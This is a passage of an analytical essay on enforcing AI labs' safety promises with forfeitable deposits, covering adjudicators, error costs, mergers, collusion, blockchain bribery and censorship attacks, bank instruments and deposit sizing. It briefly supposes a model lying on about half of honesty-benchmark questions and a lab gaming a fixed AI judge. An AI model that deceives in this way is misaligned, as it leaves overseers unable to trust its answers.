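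Votes by token holders don't require such appointments. In systems such as UMA, someone proposes an answer to a question and locks up a bond. If nobody disputes the answer within a set time, it stands. If someone does, holders of a particular token vote, and those who vote against the majority lose money. This penalty gives voters a reason to take care, but also a reason to vote as they expect others to, even if they think the others are wrong.

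Buying a vote can also cost less than losing a deposit. If the tokens that usually take part in a vote are worth $200 million, a lab could buy enough to outvote everyone else for somewhat more than that. If this saved a $1 billion deposit, the lab would come out far ahead even if the scandal made its tokens worthless. In March 2025, users of Polymarket, a betting site that relied on UMA, accused a large token holder of swinging a vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. Labs would have much more reason to try this. Voters also see only public evidence, so they might have been able to settle the xAI dispute but could not uncover a model used in secret.

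An AI judge could read thousands of pages of logs quickly and cheaply. The labs could fix its weights and instructions in advance, and the proofs described earlier could show that this model produced the verdict, though not that the verdict was right. AI judges already decide some safety scores. xAI uses a separate model to grade whether Grok refused harmful requests. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of Claude, mistakes by an automatic grader affected a comparison.

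If the judge is fixed in advance and the labs can run it privately, each can try thousands of versions of its defence and submit the one that wins. If they can't run it, they have to trust whoever does. Choosing the judge at random from several models after both sides have submitted their arguments would make rehearsal harder, but most suitable models would still come from the labs in the dispute or their competitors. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that humans verify AI agents' financial transactions before these affect real-world systems. That seems a sensible minimum for a forfeit of $1 billion, so the AI judge would in effect be advising a person.

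### The cost of a wrongful finding

All of these adjudicators will sometimes be wrong. In the cryptographic protocol, an honest party never pays a penalty, except with negligible probability. Suppose an adjudicator wrongly finds an honest lab in breach in 2% of tests, and the deposit is $1 billion. The honest lab then expects to lose

0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million per test.

Both figures are invented, but the guarantee fails at any non-negligible error rate. If the errors are independent, a lab that takes 20 tests has about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one deposit without breaking a promise.

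Under the payout rule in the three-lab scheme, the honest labs as a group would get most of this money back. Each lab that the adjudicator clears collects $500 million from each lab that it finds in breach. If all three labs are honest and face the same 2% risk, each expects to receive about $19.6 million from the others' wrongful forfeits, so its net expected loss is only $0.4 million. But if A's risk is 4%, perhaps because it gives evaluators more access, and B's and C's are 1%, A's net expected loss is about $30 million per test. B and C would also profit whenever A forfeited, which would give them a reason to accuse it. Sending all forfeits to an outside fund removes that motive, but each lab then bears its full expected loss.

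A program that only compares numbers can also be wrong. Suppose a model would lie on 48% of all questions like those in MASK. On a random set of 1,000 such questions, it would reach 50% or more about 11% of the time, and the lab would lose its deposit by chance. Testers make mistakes too. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that its earlier model cards had reported refusal results for English prompts only, although the test was supposed to cover several languages. If a contract had already paid out on such a result, the correction would have come too late.

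### Can better procedure restore the guarantee?

The usual replies are to allow appeals, demand stronger evidence or take only part of the deposit in doubtful cases. Each also makes it easier for a lab that did break its promise to keep its money. Suppose that the adjudicator finds 60% of real breaches. A lab that breaks its promise then expects to lose $600 million, or $580 million more than an honest lab, and this difference is what deters it. The table adds some assumptions about each reply:

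| Procedure | Honest lab's expected loss | Expected loss after a real breach | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ruling, full forfeit | $20 million | $600 million | $580 million |
| Appeal that reverses half of wrongful findings and a tenth of correct ones | $10 million | $540 million | $530 million |
| Stricter proof, with 0.5% wrongful findings and 30% of breaches found | $5 million | $300 million | $295 million |
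| Quarter forfeit in doubtful cases | $8.75 million | $450 million | $441 million |

The appeal works well here because it reverses wrongful findings more often than correct ones. To do that, it needs new evidence or a panel that reasons differently, since a second panel that reads the same evaluator's report may repeat the first panel's mistake. The deposit also has to stay locked until the appeal is over, because an honest lab might never recover money that the contract had already paid to others.

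In this example, requiring stricter proof halves the number of breaches found. The labs could restore the original deterrent by raising the deposit to about $1.97 billion. An honest lab would then expect to lose about $9.8 million, still less than $20 million, but it would have to lock up almost twice as much money. The stricter standard would also help a lab that hides evidence, because doubtful cases would usually end in its favour.

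The figures for partial forfeits are based on the assumption that three quarters of wrongful findings are doubtful, compared with a third of correct ones. If both kinds were equally likely to be doubtful, partial forfeits would reduce the deterrent and the honest lab's loss in the same proportion, and a smaller deposit would have the same effect.

None of these procedures reduces the honest lab's loss to zero. That would require an adjudicator that never wrongly finds a breach, and the easiest way to avoid wrongful findings is to never find a breach, which would leave the commitments unenforced.

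Advance rulings would help with disputes about scope. A lab that was unsure whether a promise covered its model would have to ask before release, and could rely on the answer even if the adjudicator later changed its mind. xAI, for example, would have had to request an exemption for its coding model before releasing it. An exemption would have protected its deposit. Otherwise, a program could have applied the 50% threshold, and xAI could not have argued afterwards that the threshold did not cover coding models. This process would cause some delay, but the adjudicator would be ruling on a model that the lab had described openly. It would not help with a model that a lab wanted to keep secret, because the lab would not ask for a ruling.

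## Do known parties and a reliable ledger survive when the parties are firms?

Even a perfect adjudicator can take a lab's money only if the lab has deposited some and the deposit is still there when the ruling comes. Cryptographic protocols assume both conditions. But firms merge, split and refuse to join, and the people who run a ledger can sometimes delay or reverse a payment.

### When a party changes hands

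Suppose that in January 2026 xAI had locked up $1 billion for a year to back the honesty threshold in its framework. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In May, Elon Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" (China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). By July it had been renamed SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). None of these changes would have affected a smart contract holding the deposit, because it identifies a party only by its key. Whoever held xAI's key could have opened reports and collected the refund.

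The deposit would have survived the merger. SpaceX used a triangular merger, which left xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary. Gary Simon, a corporate attorney quoted by MEXC, said a target's earlier liabilities do not necessarily pass to the parent in such a deal. If xAI had only promised to pay a fine later, its rivals might have had trouble collecting it from SpaceX, a problem they would not have with money already locked up.

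The promise is harder to carry over. If the contract covered "models released by xAI", SpaceX could train its next model in another subsidiary, and xAI would get its refund without having broken the contract. Regulators face a similar uncertainty. The Jerusalem Post reported in April that it was unclear whether regulatory action could shut all of SpaceX out of certain markets, or only xAI.

The obvious remedy is for the contract to bind both the lab and every company under common control with it. Accountants already test for common control. SpaceX, for example, restated its past results to include xAI and the social network X because all three had been under common control. A program cannot apply this test, so the adjudicator would have to. The contract should also keep the deposit locked after a sale until the buyer accepts the promise.

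Mergers between signatories cause a different problem by reducing the penalty. In the three-lab scheme, a lab that alone withholds its report forfeits 200 units, 100 to each of the others. If A buys B, half of A's forfeit goes to its own subsidiary, and withholding costs the group only 100. Partial ownership also reduces the penalty, but by less. A lab that owned a tenth of a rival would in effect keep a tenth of whatever it forfeited to that rival. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before the merger.

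A lab can also license its model to a partner, which retrains it slightly and releases it under another name. Retraining changes the model's fingerprint, so it no longer matches anything on the ledger. The contract could count such releases as the lab's own, but someone would have to trace where the model came from.

People are even harder to bind. According to DIGITIMES, all 12 of xAI's co-founders had left by 2026. In a March post quoted in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, Musk wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Any deposit would have stayed with the company, while the people who left could have started a new lab that owed nothing. It would need a lot of money, but not necessarily much time. DIGITIMES reports that xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in 122 days, and SpaceX now rents out that kind of capacity.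 One round of the three-lab scheme takes about eight weeks, so an agreement lasting several years would have to reopen its list of parties regularly.

### Labs that never sign

How much an outsider matters depends on what the labs promise. In the two-lab example, a lab loses 3 units by publishing a test result and gains 5 by reading a rival's. If a third lab, D, refuses to sign, it can read both reports and gain 10 without losing anything. That is unfair, but A and B still get 2 each, which is better than the 0 they would get without an agreement.

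The deal is less robust if A loses more from publishing with each extra reader. Suppose A loses one more unit for each outsider, because that outsider learns how capable A's model is. A is then left with 1 unit if there is one outsider, breaks even with two and has a net loss with three.

A promise to hold a model back is much more exposed to competition from outsiders. If A and B wait six months and D does not, D can take their customers or catch up with their research. An eight-week delay would do little harm to a lab that was a year ahead of D, but it might do a great deal to one that was a month ahead. A and B would therefore want an exit clause that released them if an outsider's model passed an agreed level of capability.

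The evaluator can run the sealed test on an open-weight model without the maker's permission, because anyone can download the weights. But the maker has no deposit to lose, and nobody can recall the weights after release. A closed model from another country would be harder to test, so it might not trigger the clause reliably.

An exit clause also gives signatories a reason to help an outsider exceed the limit. A lab that regretted its promise could sell computing power or license a model to D, wait for D's release and then declare itself free. The clause could exclude outsiders that had received such help, but the adjudicator would again have to establish that they had.

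The labs could instead wait until everyone has joined, but that gives the least willing lab a veto. Under the three-lab rules, one missing deposit cancels the agreement. Six labs might do better to start once any four have paid, if those four think they can tolerate the other two staying out.

For labs in rival countries, governments would probably have to agree first. According to ABC News, Amodei considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, the most feasible international agreement. He ranks an agreement to test models before release as harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself as harder still. Deposits best suit an agreement on testing, because a test produces a report that a contract can check. But a government could undermine any deposit by reimbursing its national lab for a forfeit.

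### When all the signatories cheat

The ladder protocol's guarantees no longer hold if every party cheats. This does little harm in cryptography, where the protocol exists only to protect its own parties. But if every AI lab cheats, the public is exposed to a dangerous model and can't claim any share of the deposit.

Collusion is easiest before anyone pays a deposit. Three labs could pick an easy test and a friendly evaluator, or add a clause letting them cancel the agreement by unanimous consent. With that clause, if all three got bad results, they could cancel on 25 April, the day before the reports were due, and take back their money.

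Once the labs have made their deposits, collusion without a cancellation clause costs them more, because the outside fund collects 600 if all three withhold their reports. But if only C withholds, its 200 goes to A and B, so the labs as a group lose nothing. A and B can quietly return the money in exchange for the same favour next time.

Large commercial deals between labs would make such repayments hard to spot. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay its rival $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. If SpaceX forfeited $500 million to Anthropic, Anthropic could return it by overpaying by 40% for one month, or by about 1% over the whole contract. Nothing suggests that the deal is meant for this. Such a deal could also be used as a threat. Either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice,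 according to the passage of SpaceX's filing quoted by Willison (2026), so a lab that depended on the other's computers might hesitate to accuse it of a breach.

### Who should receive a forfeit?

Sending every forfeit to an outside beneficiary closes the loophole with C. A and B could still reimburse C, but they would have to use their own money, and the three labs together would be 200 units poorer.

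Sending forfeits outside the group has a drawback, because paying them to rivals makes collusion less stable. Suppose all three labs have agreed to withhold, and A is considering publishing. Under the three-lab rules, publishing would take A from losing 200 to gaining 200, a difference of 400. If all forfeits went outside, A would only avoid its own loss of 200. The colluding labs could try to deter A with a second, secret contract that penalized anyone who published, since penalty deposits can enforce a cartel as well as a safety agreement. But that contract would need a larger deposit if forfeits went to rivals, because A would gain more by publishing.

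One compromise is to send forfeited deposits outside the group of signatories but reserve part of the money for a signatory that publishes evidence of a plan to cheat. That would reward a lab for exposing the plan without paying rivals for every missed deadline.

The beneficiary also must not pass the money back to the labs. A fund for AI safety research might give them grants or buy computing power from them. A government treasury would be less likely to do so, though the same government may regulate the labs or buy their products. Destroying the money would avoid the problem, but then nobody would have a reason to watch for missed payments. A charity with no connection to AI seems the safest choice.

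The contract could require the charity's trustee to sign any change or cancellation with its own key. The trustee would then stand in for the honest party that the cryptographic guarantee needs. Because the charity gains from forfeited deposits, it has little reason to waive a forfeit. It should have no say in whether a breach occurred, though, since it would benefit from finding one.

Honest labs would lose money under this arrangement, because they could no longer recover most of their wrongly forfeited deposits from one another. The charity's income would also compensate the people harmed by a dangerous model only by coincidence.

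### What a reliable ledger has to do

A deposit contract relies on three properties of its ledger. *Finality* means a recorded payment stays recorded. *Timely inclusion* means a valid claim sent before the deadline is also recorded before the deadline. *No override* means nobody can freeze or redirect the money against the contract's rules.

Finality is the easiest property to get. A blockchain's computers sometimes drop their newest blocks in favour of a competing version, which is called a reorganization. In October 2026, THORChain, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, credited a deposit of 10 ether that a reorganization then erased from Ethereum, and THORChain refunded money it no longer had (채, 2026, *THORChain 스왑 중단 원인은 10 ETH 환불 버그…바이낸스 해킹 대응 아니었다*). Labs can avoid this by waiting before they act on a payment, which on Ethereum means about 15 minutes.

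### Paying to delay a claim

Timely inclusion is harder, because whoever produces a block decides what goes into it. In the two-lab swap, P2 publishes both secrets, T1 and T2, to collect P1's 100 units before Friday. P2's claim first waits in a public queue, where P1 can read T2 and learn the answer. P1 then offers block producers a large fee to include its refund, which becomes valid only after Friday and only if nobody has included P2's claim. *Bribe & Fork* (2024) describes this as a timelocked bribing attack. If it works, P1 has the answer and its 100 units, and P2 has lost 100 units despite following every rule.

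*MAD-HTLC* (2020) calculated what the bribe would cost for payments of this type on a ledger such as Bitcoin, where miners produce the blocks. Let *f* be the fee for an ordinary transaction, *f*ₐ the fee that P2 offers, and λ the smallest miner's share of total computing power. The attack then costs

(*f*ₐ − *f*)/λ + *f*.

The smallest miner is the hardest to persuade, because it gives up P2's fee now for only a λ chance of producing the block that earns the bribe. With fees of $1 and $5 and a smallest miner with 1% of the power, a bribe of $401 is enough, however large the deposit or long the deadline.

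That result assumes that P2 never raises its fee and that the bribe is big enough to persuade every miner. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) finds that longer deadlines help against smaller bribes, because some miners will take P2's fee instead of waiting for the bribe. A Bitcoin deadline of 144 blocks, about a day, is safe if the bribe is less than about 36 times P2's fee, or about 4 times in a less favourable case. To protect $1 billion against a bribe of nearly the same size, P2 would have to offer a fee of about $28 million in the better case and $250 million in the worse.

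*4-Swap* (2025) explains MAD-HTLC's remedy, which requires an extra deposit and makes P1 reveal a second secret before it can take its refund. Anyone who knows both this secret and the one in P2's claim can take all the money. If P1 tries to outbid P2, it reveals its second secret to miners, who can then take everything. P1 gains nothing, but P2 isn't paid either.

The economics are different on Ethereum, which picks a new block proposer at random every 12 seconds. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, assumed that each proposer cares only about its own block. The attacker then cannot hold out one prize for everyone to wait for, and has to outbid the defender again in each block. If the defender needs to get *N* transactions into any of the next *T* blocks and has a budget of *D*, the attacker can win only with a budget of at least

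*D* × (*T* − *N* + 1)/*N*.

The defender's best strategy is to bid *D*/*N* every time. The attacker must match that bid in all but *N* − 1 of the blocks, while the defender pays only when a transaction gets through.

A lab needs only one transaction to open its report. With a week left, or about 50,000 blocks, a budget slightly above $20,000 would get that transaction through despite an attacker with $1 billion. With two hours left, or 600 blocks, the lab would need about $1.7 million. In the earlier example, C waited until the last two hours so that it could read its rivals' reports first. Waiting would also have made it cheaper for A and B to block C's report and collect its forfeit. They would not have that motive if forfeits went to a charity.

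Berger and colleagues applied the formula to Arbitrum, a system built on top of Ethereum that held about $10 billion. Settling a dispute there can take about 60 transactions, so the defender would need $12 million. The figure falls to $5.6 million if 2% of proposers follow the default software, because the attacker would have to fill nearly the whole block to outbid the defender when one of them proposes it. It would fall below $1 million if about 20 proposers could each include the transaction.

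*Multiple Proposer Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2025) reports that Ethereum plans a change of this last kind, called FOCIL, for its Hegota upgrade. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an attacker who censors a transaction for two blocks in a row would have to compensate a proposer for lost revenue from a block, instead of for one fee.

Researchers often measure this kind of protection relative to the fee. *Price of Censorship* (2026), for example, divides the cost of bribery by the cost of the transaction and treats a ratio of 10 as strong. For a deposit, the sum at stake matters more than the fee. If the fee is $5, a ratio of 10 means that bribery costs $50, which is little protection when the forfeit is $1 billion.

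### Reversals and freezes

In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and drained a large part of its money. The contract's code had allowed the withdrawals. The following month, most of the network switched to new software that moved the money to where investors could recover it. A minority kept the old software running, and their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic.

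The DAO held a large share of all ether, so many people had a reason to support the reversal. A single lab's forfeit would probably not attract similar support. Smaller blockchains are easier to override. In August 2026, the operators of Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, discarded two hours of activity (11,000 blocks) to undo a $74 million theft, according to *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026). If labs had opened their test reports during those two hours, the reversal would have erased the proof that they had met the deadline, but their rivals would still have read the reports.

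Ethereum's users also count on being able to override the ledger. Berger and colleagues note a widespread belief that an attacker with enough control to censor transactions outright could do so for at most seven days before the community changed the software. That belief is the main reason systems like Arbitrum allow about a week for disputes.

If a deposit is in stablecoins, tokens meant to be worth one dollar each, the company that issues them can also stop payment. After hackers stole about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, the issuers Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Another $2.4 billion was in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. Binance itself put the frozen assets at US$2.54 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security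 incident* (2026).

These powers are useful against thieves, but they can also affect other people. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reported that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers. A court in Abu Dhabi later ordered 18 firms, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). A lab about to lose its deposit could ask a court for a similar order, which would keep the tokens from moving even though the smart contract required the payment.

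Labs could avoid the issuer by depositing ether, but the deposit's value would then change with ether's price. If ether fell by 10%, a $1 billion deposit would lose $100 million in value, weakening the deterrent unless the lab topped it up.

### Banks and insurers instead of a blockchain

Bentov and Kumaresan used Bitcoin because they wanted a protocol for strangers. A few large companies with lawyers and bank accounts can lock up money in other ways.

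In a *bank escrow*, each lab gives its deposit to a bank, which releases it under a written agreement. If the labs dispute a payment, the bank will usually hold the money until they settle or a court decides.

A *standby letter of credit* is a bank's own promise to pay a beneficiary who presents specified documents before an expiry date. The bank checks only whether the documents match the terms and does not judge the underlying dispute. This arrangement resembles a claim-or-refund payment, with the evaluator's signed statement as the witness. The lab may not have to lock up the full sum in cash, although the bank will charge a fee and may ask for collateral.

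With a *surety bond*, an insurer guarantees that the lab will keep its promise. The insurer normally investigates a claim before paying and can raise the lab's own defences against it. If it pays, it seeks repayment from the lab. It therefore has a reason to check the lab's safety record before issuing the bond, but also a reason to resist paying.

The speeds and sums below are rough estimates, and they leave aside whether a court would enforce the forfeit clause itself.

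| | Who can block payment | Who can reverse it | Speed | Largest credible sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blockchain | Block producers, for a time; the issuer of a stablecoin | Most of the network acting together | Minutes to an hour | Billions, though a larger deposit attracts more bribery and hacking |
| Bank escrow | The bank, a court, or a lab that disputes the payment | A court, by ordering repayment | Days if undisputed, otherwise months or years | Several billion |
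| Standby letter of credit | The bank, if the documents do not match; a court, mainly in cases of fraud | A court, by ordering repayment | About a week | Several billion, if a group of banks shares the risk |
| Surety bond | The insurer, while it investigates; a court | A court, by ordering repayment | Weeks to years | Hundreds of millions, perhaps more from a group of insurers |

For labs in the same country, a letter of credit payable to the charity looks like the best of the four options. It is slower than a blockchain, but a week's delay hardly matters when the test takes longer than that, and nobody can defeat the claim by bribing a block producer. The labs could still use a blockchain to record their sealed plans and reports, since no money is at risk there.

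The labs would have to choose the bank carefully. SpaceX's June filing lists more than 20 banks that were to manage its share sale, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citigroup. A bank that hopes for more of a lab's business might look harder for a mistake in the documents, so the terms should require as few documents as possible, ideally a single signed statement from the evaluator.

The case for a blockchain is stronger when the labs are in rival countries. An American lab and a Chinese lab may each doubt that a bank in the other's country would pay against its government's wishes. If they used ether, neither government could stop the payment by ordering one bank to withhold it, although each could still forbid its own labs to take part.

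## How large would the deposit have to be?

Whether a bank or a smart contract holds the deposit, the labs have to agree on its size. It must be large enough that a lab won't choose to break its promise and lose the money, but small enough that labs are willing to join.

### The deterrence condition

Let *g* be what a lab gains by breaking its promise, *D* the total it would forfeit, and *p* the chance that a breach leads to a forfeit. A breach then costs the lab *pD* on average. A lab that cares only about money, and is rich enough to bear the risk, keeps its promise if

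*pD* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *D* ≥ *g*/*p*.

When the two sides are equal, the lab does equally well either way, so the deposit should be slightly larger in practice.

In the two-lab example, a lab that withholds its report saves 3 units. The contract detects every missing report, so *p* = 1 and any deposit above 3 is enough, which is why 4 worked. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, derived the same rule for goods such as a stable climate, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Each unit a country contributes costs it *a* and returns *b*, with *a* larger than *b*. A country that promised *c* units saves (*a* − *b*)*c* by contributing nothing, so its deposit must be larger than that. Their model also has a neutral institution that sees who has contributed.

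When a breach is hidden, *p* can be much lower. Someone has to find evidence, the adjudicator has to accept it, and the payment has to go through. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, *p* is only about 0.51. Strictly, the labs should also subtract the chance of a wrongful forfeit from *p*. Delay also weakens the deterrent. If the gain comes now and the forfeit comes two years later, the deposit has to be about 17% larger to deter a lab that discounts future money at 8% a year.

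### Occasional checks with a penalty

Cryptographers have formalized the idea that a check can deter cheating without catching all of it. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2007) defined protocols for parties that are willing to cheat but want to avoid detection. They thought this described many companies and political institutions, which weigh the gain from cheating against the embarrassment of exposure. Their protocols catch any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the *deterrence factor*. A cheater who isn't caught may learn the other parties' secrets or bias the result.

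In their two-party protocol, ε, the chance of catching a cheater, depends on how many copies of a program are checked. One party encrypts the program so that the other can run it without seeing any private data. The first party supplies two encrypted copies, and the second picks one at random, opens it to check that it is correct, and runs the unopened copy. A cheater who tampers with one copy has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten copies, of which the checker opens nine, the chance rises to 90%.

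Aumann and Lindell first considered a definition that required the protocol to catch every cheating party with probability ε, but a party that cheats in only one run out of a hundred has at most a 1% chance of being caught in a given run. They therefore defined ε relative to the probability that the party cheats. The labs need to define *p* the same way, as the chance of a forfeit given a breach. They can't estimate *p* by counting forfeits, because a scheme with no forfeits might have honest members or evaluators that miss breaches.

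Embarrassment does little to a party that can come back under a new name. Faust, Hazay and colleagues, in *Financially Backed Covert Security* (2022), therefore added deposits:

1. Every party pays the same deposit to a judge, which can be a smart contract.
2. The parties run *t* copies of the computation and then open *s* of them, which exposes a cheat with probability *s*/*t*.
3. A party that finds a false message sends the evidence to the judge, which recomputes only the disputed step.
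4. The judge destroys the cheater's deposit and returns the others.

They showed that, except with negligible probability, at least one cheater loses its deposit if an honest party detects cheating, and no honest party loses its own. Judging is also cheap. At August 2021 prices, setting up and completing an honest three-party run on Ethereum cost about $71 in fees. The most expensive dispute they measured, over steps of a trillion operations each, cost about $828. Those prices apply to breaches that a program can check. An evaluator who has to interview engineers will charge more.

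The protocols that Faust and colleagues start from prevent a cheater from quitting without leaving evidence once it learns that the check will expose its cheating. Likewise, if an evaluator announces which of a lab's models it will audit and the lab then withdraws that model, the contract should treat the withdrawal as a breach.

Faust and colleagues don't specify the size of the deposit, but the minimum follows from the deterrence condition. If the check catches half of all cheats, the deposit has to be at least 2*g*, twice the gain from cheating. If the check catches 90%, about 1.1*g* is enough.

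### A worked example

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported from a securities filing. The other figures in this example are illustrative. If breaking a promise would give the company a head start worth 5% of that revenue, then *g* is $850 million. With *p* = 0.5, the deposit has to be

$850 million / 0.5 = $1.7 billion.

If the company could earn 8% a year on that money elsewhere, locking it up would cost $136 million a year, even if the company kept every promise. One eight-week round of the three-lab scheme would cost about $21 million.

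Revenue probably overstates the gain, because serving extra customers costs money, but customers won through a head start may stay for years. The 8% may also be too high for a deposit held at a bank. *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* notes that money locked in a cryptocurrency protocol earns no interest, whereas an ordinary security deposit can. If an escrow account paid 4%, the net cost would fall to $68 million a year.

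The result depends heavily on *g* and *p*. Each cell below gives the deposit, followed by the yearly cost of locking it up at 8%:

| Gain from a breach | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $170 million (1% of the quarter's revenue) | $189 million; $15 million | $340 million; $27 million | $1.7 billion; $136 million |
| $850 million (5%) | $944 million; $76 million | $1.7 billion; $136 million | $8.5 billion; $680 million |
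| $3.4 billion (20%) | $3.8 billion; $302 million | $6.8 billion; $544 million | $34 billion; $2.7 billion |
| $51 billion (market leadership) | $57 billion; $4.5 billion | $102 billion; $8.2 billion | $510 billion; $41 billion |

The last row is for a hypothetical breach that would make a lab the market leader and raise its revenue by 25% for three years. At the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the gain would be $51 billion. Even with a 50% chance of forfeiting the deposit, the lab would have to lock up $102 billion, or one and a half times its annual revenue. A lab that expected to win the whole market would gain even more, so no plausible deposit would deter it.

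The gain can also change after the labs have set the deposit. If a lab discovers halfway through the agreement that its new model is far ahead of its rivals', *g* might double to $1.7 billion, and a deposit of $1.7 billion with *p* = 0.5 would no longer deter it. The contract could require a larger deposit, but the lab could refuse, and the most it could lose by refusing is the deposit it has already made.

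### Better checks or more money?

The labs can lower the deposit by paying for more audits. Suppose a lab releases ten models a year and an evaluator audits five of them at random. If the lab cheats on one model before it knows which five will be audited, and an audit never misses a breach, *p* is 0.5. With nine audits, *p* is 0.9 and the deposit falls from $1.7 billion to $944 million. That frees $756 million, which saves the lab about $60 million a year. Each of the four extra audits is worth up to about $15 million to the lab, which is probably far more than an audit would cost.

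This assumes that the lab cheats on only one model. If it cheated on all ten, it would gain $8.5 billion and forfeit $1.7 billion, so a single deposit would not deter it. The labs could put up a separate deposit for each model, which would be expensive, or reuse one deposit for one model at a time. Gerber and Wichardt suggest a similar approach for large contributions, which they split into steps, with members getting their deposits back after each step and using them again for the next. Each audit would have to finish before the lab got its refund, and the next release would have to wait for the next deposit.

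### Equal penalties, unequal burdens

Two labs that face the same penalty can pay very different amounts to take part. *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* measures this with the *net present cost of participation*,

χ = Σ (*d*ₜ − *r*ₜ) η(*t*),

where *d*ₜ is what a party deposits at time *t*, *r*ₜ is what it gets back, and η(*t*) is the value today of one unit at that time. A lab that deposits 100 now and recovers it in a year, at 8%, has a cost of 100 − 92.6 = 7.4. A protocol is *financially fair* if every honest party has the same cost, even when others cheat.

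The ladder protocol costs some participants far more than others. The paper simulated it for 55 traders who use Bitcoin, borrow at a low rate of 2.38% a year and all behave honestly. The first trader deposits one unit for 55 rounds of about an hour each, and the last deposits 54 units for 108 rounds. Participation costs the first about 0.015% of a unit and the last about 1.63%, more than a hundred times as much. A rougher calculation in the same paper gives 0.0011% and 0.49%. With a unit of $1 million, which is realistic for the futures contracts in the example, the last trader would pay about $16,000 each time the protocol runs.

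Six labs would face a smaller version of this problem. If each penalty were $340 million, the last lab on the ladder would lock up $1.7 billion and the first $340 million. Keeping these deposits locked for a year would cost the last lab $136 million and the first $27 million.

The labs could take turns in the expensive position. The paper proves that rotation equalizes the costs exactly only at a few specific discount rates, and concludes that it fails in practice. Requiring exact equality seems too strict for labs. If six labs rotated through all six positions within about a year, the remaining differences would be small compared with the cost of a single round, as long as the deposits stayed the same and nobody left early.

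Shrinking the deposits until nobody minds the difference is a worse idea. In a game the paper considers, where the winner's reward is much larger than the deposit, the last player does best by waiting for the result and quitting if it has lost. Repeated play might normally discourage this, but in the paper's setting players can return under new pseudonyms. Labs can't change their names so easily, and a lab that quit once might find that nobody wanted to deal with it again. But then the lab's concern for its reputation would be what deterred it from quitting, and the deposit would add little.

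Some protocols also compensate honest parties unequally. In Nakai and Shinagawa's *Secure Computation with Non-Equivalent Penalties in Constant Rounds*, one party, the *aggregator*, can receive more than the agreed penalty. With six labs and a penalty of 100, the aggregator publishes its secret and collects 400 from each of four labs. Those four then publish their secrets and collect 500 each from the aggregator. If one of the four quits instead of publishing, the aggregator has received 1,600 and paid out 1,500, leaving it with 100. If all four quit, it keeps the full 1,600.

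This requires the aggregator to lock up 2,100, while the other five labs lock up 500 each. The aggregator also profits more when more of its rivals fail, which gives it an incentive to make them fail if it can. The protocol's advantage is that it takes only eight steps for any number of parties, but this hardly matters to labs.

A contract that collects equal deposits at the same time and returns them at the same time is financially fair by the paper's definition, but that definition applies one discount rate to everyone. If lab A can borrow at 5% and lab B at 15%, the same $1.7 billion deposit costs A $85 million a year and B $255 million. B may also be much smaller. If B's quarterly revenue were $1 billion, a head start worth 5% of that would bring it $50 million, and a $100 million deposit would deter it at *p* = 0.5. Requiring $1.7 billion from B would keep it out of the contract.

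Setting deposits in proportion to revenue looks fairer, but a small lab's deposit can then be too low compared with what it stands to gain. A head start that lets B overtake A may be worth far more than 5% of B's current revenue. The labs would have to estimate *g* for each member, and each would want a low estimate for itself.

### When would a lab join?

A lab's deposit has to be large enough to deter it but cheap enough for it to accept. Let *V* be what the agreement is worth to the lab each year, after the cost of keeping its own promise, and let *r* be the yearly cost of locking up one unit of money. Leaving aside wrongful forfeits, the lab accepts only if *rD* ≤ *V*. Since *D* must be at least *g*/*p*, a workable deposit exists only if

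*V* ≥ *rg*/*p*.

At 8% a year and *p* = 0.5, the agreement has to be worth at least 16% of the gain from a breach, or $136 million in the example. At *p* = 0.1, it has to be worth at least 80%. Poor detection therefore makes the deposit larger and makes it harder to persuade labs to accept it. Refunding the money quickly helps. In the published version of *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009), a member gets its deposit back as soon as it has contributed its share.

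This calculation assumes that the other labs won't reach an agreement if the lab stays out. If two other labs would go ahead without it, the lab in the earlier example gets 10 by staying out and reading their reports, compared with 7 by joining and publishing too. It has a reason to join only if its refusal would stop the others.

Gerber and Wichardt handle this the way the three-lab scheme does, by refunding everyone unless everyone pays. Paying is then risk-free if the deposit costs nothing to administer. But with even a small fee, there are two stable outcomes, one where everyone pays and one where nobody does because each lab expects the others to refuse. The labs would need a way to coordinate on the better outcome, such as a common signing date.

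Each member must also be able to afford both the deposit and its promised contribution. In Gerber and Wichardt's model, if *e* is the most a member can spend, its promised contribution cannot exceed *e*/(2*a* − *b*). An agreement can therefore fail because the contributions it requires are too large, even if every member wants it to succeed.

### Bankruptcy

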